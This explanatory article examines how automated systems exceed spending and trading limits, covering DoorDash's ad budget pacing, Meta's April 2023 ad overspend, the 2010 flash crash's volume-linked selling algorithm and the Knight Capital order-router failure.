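*Smart Fast Finish* (Garg, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) explains how DoorDash could exceed a spending limit even though it stopped showing ads on time. DoorDash charges for an ad only if the customer places an order after clicking, and the order may come later.

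Suppose a campaign aims to spend $100 in a day. By 9 p.m. it has recorded $90 in charges, and clicks that customers have already made will lead to another $15. The software calculates that $10 is left and keeps showing ads, but the total would reach $105 even if it stopped immediately.

DoorDash made this worse by trying to avoid unspent budgets. It used a method called fast finish, which stops all throttling near the end of the day if a campaign still has money left. The burst of ads produces many clicks just before the campaign reaches its goal, and the resulting orders arrive afterwards. LinkedIn had used fast finish earlier, planning to spend the budget in 22 hours and leaving the last two to spend whatever remained.

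In the last week of May 2024, large companies' campaigns on DoorDash overspent their goals by about 11.5%. They overspent by nearly 25% in the first week of June, when fewer campaigns had used up their monthly budgets. A campaign that overspent by 25% every day would use a 30-day budget in 24 days, then show no ads for the rest of the month.

### A later and slower finish

To fix this, DoorDash starts the fast finish later for campaigns that have overspent before, which gives normal pacing more time to reach the goal gradually. It also reduces throttling step by step, typically over an hour, instead of stopping it at once. A campaign that had been skipping 60% of auctions would skip 59% a minute later, then 58%, and so on.

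The start time depends on the campaign's past spending divided by its goals, a ratio called *OR*:

start = earliest start + (latest start − earliest start) × √((*OR* − lowest *OR*) / (highest *OR* − lowest *OR*)).

Garg and colleagues give sample settings in which the start moves from 85% to 95% of the way through the day as the ratio rises from 1.03 to 1.50. The table applies these settings to a 24-hour campaign and compares the square-root formula with a straight line between the same two points.

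| Past spending, relative to goal | Start with the square root | Start with a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 103% | 8:24 p.m. | 8:24 p.m. |
| 110% | 9:20 p.m. | 8:45 p.m. |
| 125% | 10:03 p.m. | 9:31 p.m. |
| 150% | 10:48 p.m. | 10:48 p.m. |

The square root makes a large difference for campaigns with moderate overspending, which a straight line would barely delay.

The formula created a new problem because its output changes the data used to calculate it. A later start reduces overspending, so the next calculation gives an earlier start, and overspending returns. To prevent this, DoorDash's engineers let the start time move only later and recalculated it from scratch at intervals that could range from a week to six months. Between these recalculations, a campaign whose traffic has fallen could have a start time too late to spend its budget.

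### What the tests found

The engineers first simulated one high-spending campaign and measured how many hours it ran before reaching its daily goal. The campaign ran 6% longer with the square-root formula than with a straight line. Reducing throttling gradually added 3% compared with stopping it abruptly. Together, the changes made the campaign run more than 8% longer than it did under DoorDash's existing system.

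They then ran a one-week live test, splitting each campaign's budget between the old method and the new one.

| Campaigns | Extra time running per day | Overspend, old method | Overspend, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45 minutes | 7.0% | 4.7% |
| Largest 28 | 48 minutes | 7.7% | 4.1% |

The new method cut overspending by about a third overall and by nearly half for the largest campaigns. Splitting each budget is a good test design because it compares each campaign with itself. But the test lasted only a week, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that statistically significant results are hard to get from a limited number of campaigns. They also don't report how much money went unspent, which is the main risk of finishing the budget later.

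DoorDash now uses the method, though a 4.7% overspend remains because the underlying delay does. A more direct fix would count the expected cost of recent clicks as already spent. In the earlier example, the software would add the expected $15 to the recorded $90 and stop at once. That would require good predictions of which clicks lead to orders, whereas DoorDash's method needs only data on each campaign's past overspending. Predictions that were too high would also leave budgets unspent.

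Yahoo's system, *Mystique* (2024), paces more than $1 billion of advertising a year by adjusting bids. It sets a target curve for each campaign's spending over the day and continually updates the bids to follow it. In a simulated marketplace, it used up budgets while winning more opportunities than several other methods. A curve should make a last-minute rush less likely, but a controller that followed only recorded charges would still react late if those charges arrived late. Garg and colleagues leave open whether their fix would work in a system that lowers bids instead of skipping auctions.

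DoorDash could avoid most of the delay by charging for clicks. It charges for orders instead because they are closer to what restaurants want, and because the platform then earns money only when the restaurant makes a sale. But orders come later than clicks, which makes the budget harder to enforce.

### What platforms promise about daily budgets

DoorDash's daily goal is a soft limit that the company sets for itself. Advertisers agree to be billed up to double their daily budget, so a campaign that overspends its goal by 25% may still be well within that amount.

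Most large platforms treat a "daily budget" as an average. The table shows what an advertiser with a daily budget of $100 could pay, according to Google's *About spending limits*, OpenAI's *Daily budgets*, Meta's *Budgets* and Amazon Ads' *New sponsored ads daily budgeting policy and options* (2023).

| Platform | Most in one day | Limit over a longer period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $200 for most campaigns | $3,040 a month |
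| ChatGPT ads | $200 | $700 a week |
| Meta | $125 | average of $100 a day |
| Amazon | $200 | average of $100 a day over a month |

Some of these figures vary. Jon Loomer Digital's *Increased Budget Flexibility* quotes a Meta notice about a change, then being introduced for some advertisers, that allows spending of up to 75% over the daily budget ($175 here), with a limit of $700 a week. An Amazon Ads guide gives the figure as 25%, but the company's 2023 announcement gives it as 100% and adds that advertisers can change it in their settings. eBay (2025) calls its version a "target daily budget" and averages it over the calendar month.

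Google sets no daily spending limit for campaigns that pay only for conversions, though the monthly limit still applies. Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget* says advertisers can't opt out of overdelivery or use the average daily budget as a strict daily cap.

Google aims to spend the full monthly amount even if a campaign is scheduled only for weekends. An advertiser with a $10 daily budget and eight weekend days in the month might expect to spend $80, but Google could charge up to $160.

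Google does guarantee that advertisers won't be billed more than their limit. If a campaign with a daily limit of $20 receives $23 worth of clicks because the software stopped the ads too late, Google charges $20 and covers the other $3. Google therefore has a reason to fix delays, since it bears their cost. Google Cloud, by contrast, charges customers for any spending over their caps.

### Limits on how often one person sees an ad

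A budget limits total spending, but not how often each person sees an ad. If each view costs 1 cent, $100 buys 10,000 views, which could mean 10,000 people seeing the ad once or 500 people seeing it 20 times. A frequency cap limits how many times the same person can see an ad in a given period. With a cap of three, spending the full $100 in that period requires showing the ad to at least 3,334 people.

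As with a daily cap on notifications, the software can check how many times a person has seen an ad before it considers bids, so a high bid can't override the frequency cap. Chen associates frequency requirements mainly with brand advertising, which aims to reach many people rather than make an immediate sale. The cap depends on the platform recognizing each person. If it can't link someone's phone and laptop, that person could see the ad up to twice as often as the cap allows. A strict cap can also leave part of the budget unspent if the target audience is small.

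### What the money buys

Platforms normally control the total bill well. They control daily spending much less tightly, but it mostly stays within the terms they publish. Cost targets are the weakest of these limits because they depend on good predictions and well-coordinated controllers. Meta's cost targets failed badly in April 2023.

None of these limits measures whether an ad changed what people did. Suppose a restaurant spends $1,000 on ads and gets 100 orders from people who clicked, or $10 per order. If 80 of those people would have ordered anyway, the ads produced only 20 extra orders, at $50 each. A system set to maximize orders at $10 or less each can meet this goal by showing ads to regular customers, because they are likely to order and all their orders count.

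To find the cost of an extra order, the restaurant would need an A/B test that withholds its ads from some people. The platform could then set the target in terms of extra orders. But the test needs many customers and takes time, so a controller that adjusts bids every few minutes would have to rely on another prediction.

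## Meta's advertising overspend of April 2023

On Sunday, April 23, 2023, Meta's ad system used up many advertisers' daily budgets within a few hours, often while their customers were asleep. Some of the advertisers that lost the most, relative to their normal spending, had relied on a cost cap (the most an advertiser will pay per sale) and set their budget cap many times higher than they expected to spend.

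### What happened that Sunday

On its status page, reproduced in Value Added Resource's *Facebook Ads Glitch Sends Brands Into Panic* (2023), Meta said the problem began at 1 a.m. Pacific time (4 a.m. in New York). AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?* put the overspending between roughly 2 and 8 a.m. New York time, so it may have started before Meta said it did. Meta temporarily stopped showing ads on its Audience Network, which places ads in other companies' apps. Meta marked the problem resolved at 7:40 p.m. New York time, according to MediaPost's *System Glitch Causes Significant Facebook Advertising Overspend*.

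CNBC's *Meta just suffered a major Facebook ad glitch* (2023) reported that, despite pacing, one client of the marketing agency Intensify had spent 90% of its daily budget by 9 a.m. The agency's clients paid roughly three times as much as usual to gain a customer.

Prices rose because so many campaigns were bidding at once for the few people online, which made ads more expensive without making them more useful. Brandon Biancalani of Modifly told Digiday's *Marketing Briefing* that much of the agency's clients' spending happened within one or two hours. About 36% of the more than 3,000 companies in the analytics firm Varos's data paid at least double their usual price per thousand views.

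Another analytics firm, Triple Whale, looked at roughly 2,300 US shops and found that they spent 147% more than on a typical Sunday, according to Silicon Republic. The firm also said clicks were flat, which means each click cost about two and a half times as much as usual.

### What Meta explained

In Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Ad System Went Nuts and Ripped Off Customers*, Meta said a technical issue had caused "some miscalibration" in campaigns aimed at certain sales objectives, so they spent faster and their costs varied more. In a message to a group of advertisers, quoted in Search Engine Land's *A catastrophic Meta bug caused overspending, higher-than-average CPA’s*, the company blamed "a problem with an automated system" and said it had taken measures to improve its systems. It didn't identify the system or describe the measures.

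In AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch*, four advertisers said Meta's sales representatives had traced the problem at least partly to web-to-app optimization. This was one of a group of machine-learning tools that gave Meta more control over targeting and bidding, and the company had been urging advertisers to turn it on. AdExchanger also reported that cost caps had stopped working. Meta's public statements didn't mention cost caps or explain how a fault in one tool could have disabled them.

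Cost caps may have kept working for other advertisers. The advertising technology firm Proxima, which gave CNBC data on 108 companies, said the glitch had not affected those with cost caps. Both reports could be right if the caps failed only in accounts using web-to-app optimization, where AdExchanger thought the failure occurred, but confirming this would require Meta's records.

### Why the budget caps were so high

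A cost cap normally keeps spending low because ads can bring in only so many sales at the price the advertiser will pay for each one. If a celebrity praises a company's pillowcases on television, many more people will buy them, and the company can profitably spend far more on ads that day. A tight budget cap would stop the ads when they were working best. Advertisers therefore often set the budget cap at 10 to 20 times what they planned to spend in a day and relied on the cost cap to control ordinary spending.

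Once the cost cap failed, only the budget cap still limited spending. AdExchanger documented two cases, the smaller one in *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error*.

| | Homemade clothing shop | Larger advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| Usual Sunday spending | $50 to $150 | $2,000 to $3,000 |
| Daily budget cap | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Spending on April 23 | $12,500 | $60,000 |
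| Multiple of usual spending | 83 to 250 | 20 to 30 |
| Share of budget cap | 125% | 120% |

The shop's owner rarely spent $1,000 in a day, but had spent more than $5,000 a few times when influencers or news stories mentioned her clothes. Her $10,000 cap left room for an even better day. She had turned on web-to-app optimization because Meta suggested it. She said the traffic she got on April 23 was less than $100 of advertising usually brought her.

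The larger advertiser would have investigated if Monday's report had shown an unusual $5,000 of spending on Sunday. But by 9 a.m. on Sunday, the account had already spent $60,000, with no recorded sales.

Advertisers whose budget cap was close to their normal spending also wasted money, but they could lose little more than one day's budget.

### The 125% rule

Meta told Gizmodo that it had no evidence of spending more than 25% over any daily budget, the most its rules then allowed. A representative gave the same assurance to a marketing chief whose company had spent $50 million on Meta ads the year before. According to AdExchanger's *Meta Has Lost The Pulse Of Its Customer Base*, he replied that reaching the budget cap at all had put his department in a difficult position, because the money was gone and had produced no sales.

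Both documented cases fit Meta's account. The clothing shop's spending was exactly 125% of its cap, which suggests that the budget limit eventually stopped the ads. Early reports said that Meta had spent more than double some daily caps, and Search Engine Land reported spending of up to four times the daily budget. Some of those advertisers may have been comparing their spending with what they had planned to spend, not with the cap in their settings. Measured against its planned spending, the larger advertiser overspent by at least 20 times without breaking Meta's rule.

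But the advertisers complained mainly about the cost caps, and the 125% rule doesn't address that complaint. They had agreed to spend $10,000 or $50,000 only if the ads brought in sales at a set cost per sale. AdExchanger argued that if the budget caps had failed and the cost caps had worked, "it would hardly matter", because any extra spending would have brought in profitable sales.

That reasoning is mostly right, though a small shop could still run short of cash while waiting for customers' payments. It also depends on the cost cap being a hard limit. Advertisers treated it as one, but ad platforms usually treat cost targets as soft. Because advertisers trusted their cost caps, they had loosened their budgets, which were the more dependable limit.

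### Losses and refunds

Nobody has published a reliable total. AdExchanger's first report guessed that refunds could reach nine figures, because the dozen or so advertisers it had heard from had lost millions between them. It later wrote that Meta had misspent tens of millions of dollars and probably hundreds of millions. Barry Hott, a marketing consultant, told CNBC that the overall effect might be "pretty small" compared with other errors over the years.

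The Verge's *Meta’s ‘set it and forget it’ AI ad tools are misfiring* (2024) reports that Meta's ad revenue was $35.64 billion in the first quarter of 2024, up 27% in a year, which implies about $310 million a day in early 2023. A loss of $300 million would equal nearly a day's ad revenue, and a loss that large is possible only if the fault affected a large share of Meta's advertisers.

On May 2, Meta said that "some ad accounts" would get compensation. Six agency executives told AdExchanger to expect refunds of half to two-thirds of the day's spending, probably as credit for more Meta ads. At that rate, the larger advertiser would still have lost $20,000 to $30,000.

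Meta did not notify every affected account. Advertisers had to discover the problem, file a claim and document their normal spending and returns over the preceding weeks. The clothing shop's owner provided little information beyond the amount she had lost, and Meta rejected her claim within days. Two weeks after the glitch, she still expected compensation but was borrowing to cover the shortfall.

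Meta began issuing some refunds on May 12. Bloomberg, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*, found the amounts inconsistent and said it was unclear why some businesses got more than others. Meta apologized for "any inconvenience". Even a guarantee like Google's, which covers spending above the published limit, wouldn't have helped the two advertisers in the table, because Meta had spent no more than 125% of their budgets.

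### Complaints since 2024

Advertisers reported similar trouble on February 14, 2024. RC Williams, co-founder of the agency 1-800-D2C, told The Verge that Meta spent about 75% of two clients' daily budgets in under a couple of hours, at roughly ten times the usual price per view. The clients were using Advantage+ shopping campaigns, where the advertiser supplies the ads, a goal and a budget, and Meta's software makes most other decisions. Williams said the software had overspent repeatedly since then and failed to keep to cost caps.

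Meta acknowledged a bug on February 14 and refunded the agency almost a month later, but Williams said the company never explained what had happened. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge in April that it had fixed "a few technical issues" and that its ad system was working as expected for the vast majority of advertisers. The agency stopped using Advantage+ and went back to setting up campaigns by hand, which took an extra 10 to 20 minutes.

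In Marketing Brew's *‘It can crush our business’* (2024), Ashvin Melwani of the supplement company Obvi described a campaign that normally spent about $280 an hour but spent $6,000 in one hour. Meta replied that it had reduced the number of disruptions from the previous year. In late 2025, advertisers told AdExchanger that campaigns sometimes spent 150% or more of a daily budget in the first hour of the day (*Meta’s Ad Platform Is Going Haywire In Time For The Holidays (Again)*, 2025).

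These accounts come from advertisers with a grievance, many of them anonymous, so they can't show how common the problem is. But they suggest that whatever Meta changed after April 2023 did not reliably prevent sudden overspending.

### Looser controls

Several of Meta's later changes have given advertisers weaker limits. In *Introducing Graph API v23.0 and Marketing API v23.0*, Ferraz (2025) announced that Meta would gradually raise the amount it can spend over an advertiser's daily budget from 25% to 75%. Under the new rule, the clothing shop could have lost $17,500 in a day instead of $12,500, and the weekly maximum of $70,000 wouldn't have prevented this.

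An optional feature can raise the daily maximum further. Meta's *Ad Set Budget Sharing* (2025) explains that groups of ads in one campaign can share up to 20% of their budgets with each other. A group with a $10 budget could receive another $2, and the 75% allowance would then apply to the $12 total, so the group could spend up to $21 in a day.

Meta has also removed a cap that let advertisers limit how much of a campaign's budget went to existing customers, some of whom would have bought without seeing an ad. Patel (2026), in *ASC and AAC deprecation MAPI V25.0*, said the cap was not available in the new Advantage+ campaigns and that Meta would pause the remaining older campaigns around September 2026.

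Advertisers may soon also lose the option to exclude particular ad placements. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements*, reported that Meta had told some advertisers it would remove this option and the option to exclude whole platforms, but had not given a date. In 2023, an advertiser that had excluded the Audience Network would have avoided the overspending there.

More recent complaints are about the offers shown in ads. In *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts*, Hutchinson (2026) described copied ads that could show discounts from a shop's website even though the shop had turned promotions off in the original ad. This could happen because a separate account setting controlled whether Meta could use those offers. Meta's new terms, which took effect on October 30, 2026, make advertisers solely responsible for its AI edits, according to Rijo (2026) in *Meta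 makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*.

### How high to set the outer limit

As long as a cost cap works, a high budget cap seems harmless. Spending never reaches it on ordinary days, and it allows extra sales on exceptional ones. Advertisers therefore have a reason to keep raising it, and they find out what protection they have given up only when the cost cap fails.

Suppose a shop usually spends $2,500 a day and is choosing between budget caps of $5,000 and $50,000. The higher budget cap earns it an extra $10,000 a year from days of unusual demand. If the cost cap fails under the 125% rule, the shop could lose $62,500 with the higher budget cap or $6,250 with the lower one. The difference is $56,250, so the higher budget cap pays off only if such failures happen less often than about once every five and a half years. Under the 175% rule, they would have to be almost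 eight years apart.

The shop could keep the lower cap and raise it when it expects more demand. Jon Loomer's *Updates to Meta Ads Budgeting* describes a feature that lets advertisers schedule budget increases for particular hours. This works for a planned sale but not for a surprise mention on television.

Another option is a rule that pauses the campaign if it spends $5,000 without enough sales. This rule would have paused the campaign during the overspend of April 23, but would not pause it during a sudden rush of customers. Meta said its spending reports remained accurate that day, so software checking them every few minutes could have stopped the larger advertiser's campaign at around $5,000 instead of $60,000. Triple Whale, which sells such software, recommended automatic rules that afternoon.

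The rule should count sales from the shop's own records, so that an error in Meta's predictions can't disable both the rule and the cost cap. It also has to allow for customers who take a few hours to buy, or it will sometimes pause a good campaign. It has to run often, since Obvi's campaign spent $6,000 in one hour.

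## The flash crash of May 2010: a selling rate tied to market volume

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell about 5% in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Just before the fall, a mutual fund company had started an automated program to sell stock index futures. The program followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. It had a limit on how fast it could sell, which worked as designed, unlike Meta's cost caps in 2023. But the limit rose and fell with the market's trading volume, which soared during the crash, so the program could sell faster as buyers withdrew.

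### What an execution algorithm does

An investor who sells a large holding all at once gets a poor price, because each sale uses up the best remaining offer to buy. An execution algorithm splits the order into small pieces and sells them over time. Lehalle (2013), in *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process*, describes the task as balancing the risk of pushing the price down by selling quickly against the longer exposure to other price changes that comes with selling slowly.

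Investors often set the speed with a participation rate, the algorithm's target share of market volume. At a rate of 9%, it sells 90 contracts when the market trades 1,000 and 900 when the market trades 10,000. This usually makes sense because a busy market tends to have more buyers. Lehalle considers 9% unremarkable, since investors commonly ask for 20%.

A participation rate doesn't cap the number of contracts sold per minute, and it doesn't stop the selling when the price falls unless the investor adds a separate price limit.

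### Twenty minutes on May 6

The main official account is a joint report by staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*. The seller, which journalists identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to protect its funds against a further fall in share prices. It set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

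The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, "without regard to price or time".

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 p.m. | The steepest part of the fall begins |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | The program has sold about 35,000 contracts, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 p.m. | Trading resumes, and prices soon start to recover |
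| 2:51 p.m. | The program finishes |
| 3:08 p.m. | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the fall |

On an earlier occasion, the same firm had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of a large order, according to the joint report, as quoted in *A market impact game under transient price impact* (2013). It averaged fewer than 250 contracts a minute then, compared with about 3,750 a minute on May 6.

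The 9% rate accounts for only part of the difference. Over the previous three days, the E-mini had traded an average of 2.4 million contracts in the main 405-minute session, or about 5,900 a minute. At that volume, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and finished in roughly two hours and 20 minutes. It finished in 20 minutes instead because volume was about seven times as high.

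### How volume fed back into the selling

Some of the extra volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within seconds and avoids holding much for long. They sold many of the contracts they bought to other high-frequency traders, who quickly resold them. The joint report calls this "hot-potato" trading. Each resale adds to the volume without bringing in anyone who wants to keep the contract.

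Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute and long-term investors are willing to buy 1,000 a minute. The program sells 900, which those investors can absorb. If fast traders then trade contracts among themselves until volume reaches 40,000 a minute, the program sells 3,600 in the next minute. The investors still want only 1,000, so the fast traders are left holding 2,600. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the E-mini's short-term intermediaries, including the high-frequency traders, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them. At 2,600 a minute, they would reach that level in less than two and a half minutes.

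Lehalle describes how the stock market can add to this loop. Traders who buy futures from the program protect themselves by selling shares. The buyers of those shares may also be short-term traders, who protect themselves by selling futures. Those sales add to market volume, so the program sells more.

A simplified version of his model shows when the loop gets out of control. Let *p* be the participation rate, *B* the volume that would exist without the program, and *m* the number of contracts that change hands for each one the program sells, including that first sale. Then

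next minute's sales = *p* × (*B* + *m* × this minute's sales).

If *p* × *m* is below 1, sales settle at *pB* / (1 − *pm*). If the product is 1 or more, sales keep growing until the order is finished. The table assumes *B* is 10,000 contracts a minute.

| Contracts traded per contract sold (*m*) | Sales per minute at a 9% rate | Sales per minute at a 20% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 989 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 1,233 | 5,000 |
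| 5 | 1,636 | keep growing |
| 10 | 9,000 | keep growing |
| 12 | keep growing | keep growing |

At 9%, the loop can sustain itself only if each sale sets off a lot of trading. The program probably didn't create most of the volume on May 6, since thousands of other accounts were also trading in a nervous market. But it sold faster as volume rose, whatever the source, and its own sales added to that volume.

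### Which way the feedback runs

A limit can safely depend on something the system affects if the effect tightens the limit. For example, selling pushes the price down, so each sale brings the price closer to the level at which a price limit would stop the selling. But selling also adds to market volume, which increases the amount a participation rate allows the system to sell. The same problem would arise if a company limited its notifications to 10% of app visits, because each notification that prompted a visit would raise the limit.

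The seller could have based its 9% on the average volume of earlier days, or also capped the number of contracts it sold per minute. A cap of 1,000 would have made the sale take at least 75 minutes, however much other people traded. A price limit has a larger drawback for a seller seeking protection, because it stops the sale during the kind of fall the seller is worried about.

Waddell & Reed may have accepted the risk of selling fast. Its managers had decided to reduce their exposure to shares quickly because they feared Europe's debt crisis would spread, according to a company statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

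### The five-second pause

By 2:45:28, offers to buy the E-mini had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, then paused trading for five seconds through an automatic system called Stop Logic.

Stop Logic is designed to interrupt cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange checks whether such a cascade would move the price outside a set range, which was six index points for the E-mini. If so, the exchange pauses trading before those orders go through. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then holds an auction to find a new starting price.

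The system detects sudden jumps, so it didn't prevent a large fall made up of smaller steps. The E-mini dropped from 1,113 to 1,056 in five minutes before the pause took effect. The pause was then a hard limit on everyone, and no trader could get around it by trading more.

Prices rose about 5% over the next ten minutes. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credited the pause with giving buyers time to return. That is plausible, but the data feed also changed at about the same time. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) found in *The Flash Crash* that reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, had been increasingly delayed. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the feed began to label those trades as late. Traders may have come back because they could again tell which prices were current. Aldrich and colleagues leave open whether the pause, the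 labels or both caused the recovery.

The pause also applied only to the E-mini. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then returned to $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below those securities' 2:40 prices.

### Did the program cause the crash?

CME Group objected to the joint report's emphasis on one seller. It pointed out that the program's orders made up less than 9% of volume while it ran, and less than 5% during the worst three and a half minutes. More than half of its sales came while prices were rising.

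These figures confirm that the program kept to its limit, but they are weaker evidence that it was harmless, because hot-potato trading inflates the volume and makes the program's share look small. Kirilenko and colleagues instead compared long-term buyers and sellers, and found that in the minutes before the crash the sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than the buyers bought. The program alone sold about 35,000 by 2:45, enough to account for the whole gap.

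The selling algorithm's small share in the worst minutes may also come from basing its target on the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the previous minute's volume is only 4.5% of the current minute's.

CME Group's point about rising prices is harder to answer, because the program sold about 2,600 contracts a minute before the pause and more than 7,000 a minute afterwards, when prices were recovering. Fast selling therefore couldn't crash the market by itself, and the number of willing buyers also mattered.

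Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimate that an order of this size would normally lower prices by 0.61%, but prices fell by 5.12%. They suggest that the program's speed, about 15 times that of similar orders, caused the rest of the fall. In their explanation, other traders take very rapid selling as a sign that bad news is coming, and when no news arrives, prices rebound even if the selling continues. This explanation fits what happened after the pause, but it relies on a theoretical model, and Kyle and Obizhaeva call their discussion speculative.

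In *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer another reason for the shortage of buyers. Traders normally buy E-minis when they are cheap compared with SPY and sell SPY at the same time, which spreads the selling across both markets. If traders stop making this trade, a large seller has to rely on buyers in the futures market alone. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence for this suggestive.

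Other critics blamed the fast traders. Eric Hunsader of the data firm Nanex told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that one trader had bought 3,000 of Waddell & Reed's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds, overwhelming the systems that process market data. If he is right, the resale caused the immediate damage, but the contracts still came from Waddell & Reed's selling program.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders responded to price changes much as they had on the previous three days. Together they were never willing to hold more than about 4,000 contracts, and just before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000. Their share of daily volume fell from 34% to 29%. The market had relied on traders who could handle a huge volume but hold very little. According to Euromoney, Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, concluded that when prices are swinging,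 heavy trading can be a poor guide to how easily a large order will find buyers.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015 the US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash. According to the complaint by the CFTC (2015), his software placed four to six very large sell orders at a time, each at a different price. This is a form of spoofing, which means placing orders you intend to cancel. The orders make it look as though many people want to sell, which can push the price down.

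On May 6, Sarao's orders totaled $170 million to $200 million, or 20% to 29% of all displayed sell orders, Hedgeweek reported. He canceled them at 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall.

Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders, and in 2016 a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in jail and had given prosecutors "extraordinary cooperation", as the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported.

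His admission doesn't establish that he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues found little or no link between orders placed that far from the market price and later price changes, and they think it highly unlikely that his orders were responsible. They can't rule out that another firm's software reacted to his orders. They find the data consistent with the joint report's explanation that a large sale disrupted an already unsettled market.

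### Price bands and market-wide halts

The United States already had market-wide trading halts in 2010, but a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index couldn't trigger one after 2:30 p.m. Regulators first added pauses for individual stocks whose price moved by 10% or more within five minutes, as Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* describes.

A system called limit up-limit down later replaced these pauses. It sets a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5% either way for large companies, and blocks trades outside the band. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. Such a band would have blocked the one-cent trades in Accenture. The band can move down with the average, so it slows a long decline but doesn't set a minimum price.

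A 2017 white paper listed in the SEC's *Research and Analysis* found fewer large, quick price reversals under this system than in a period without such limits. The paper compared different periods, so calmer markets could explain part of the improvement.

On August 24, 2015, the system halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 stocks and funds. Some funds fell much further than the shares they owned. Traders would normally have bought the cheap funds and sold the shares, but that was risky because a halt could block either half of the trade. Exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a halt.

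Regulators also revised the market-wide halts. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to the coronavirus pandemic. On March 16, trading stopped almost as soon as the market opened, and the index still finished the day down 12%. A short pause can help buyers return after a fall with no lasting cause, but it can't reverse a fall caused by bad news.

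On April 4, 2025, the S&P 500 fell almost 6% after new US tariffs, but the drop wasn't large enough to trigger a market-wide halt. That year, these halts and the price bands still applied only during regular trading hours, although exchanges were preparing to trade shares almost around the clock.

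## Knight Capital, 2012: limits that could not stop orders

In 45 minutes on the morning of August 1, 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital bought and sold hundreds of millions of shares that no customer had ordered. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million. The software followed fixed rules for sending orders to exchanges and did not use machine learning. A federal rule had required automatic blocks since 2011, yet none of Knight's limits on positions and prices could stop these orders.

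### What a broker must check

By 2010 some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without the broker checking them first. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) ended this practice, known as "naked" access, through Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted it that November. The rule also covers trades that brokers make with their own money.

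The rule requires pre-trade controls, which are checks on an order before it reaches the market. A broker's software must reject an order if:

- it would take a customer over its total credit limit, or the broker over its own capital limit;
- its price or size looks like a mistake, or it seems to duplicate another order;
- it would break a legal restriction that applies before trading, such as a ban on trading a particular share.

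Someone who wants 2,000 shares at $2 might by mistake enter an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Software can catch this by comparing the order's price with the current market price.

The checks must be automatic because people react too slowly. The SEC gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

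Brokers must also count orders against a customer's limit when they send them, rather than when they trade. Suppose a customer with a $10 million limit sends fifty $1 million orders within a second. If the broker's software counts only completed trades, its total might still be zero and it might let all fifty through. Counting each order as it is sent would stop them after the tenth.

Some traders cancel most of their orders, so counting every order in full can overstate the risk. The SEC therefore lets brokers count only part of an order's value if a reasonable model predicts that few such orders will trade. If the model predicts that one in five will trade, each $1 million order counts as $200,000 and the customer can send all fifty. The limit then depends on a prediction, as LinkedIn's ceiling on unsubscriptions does.

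A broker must control these checks itself, with narrow exceptions, and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify that the checks comply with the rule. But each broker sets its own thresholds, and the rule requires only that the controls be "reasonably designed".

### Old code on one server

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the most detailed account of the failure. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The firm accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues.

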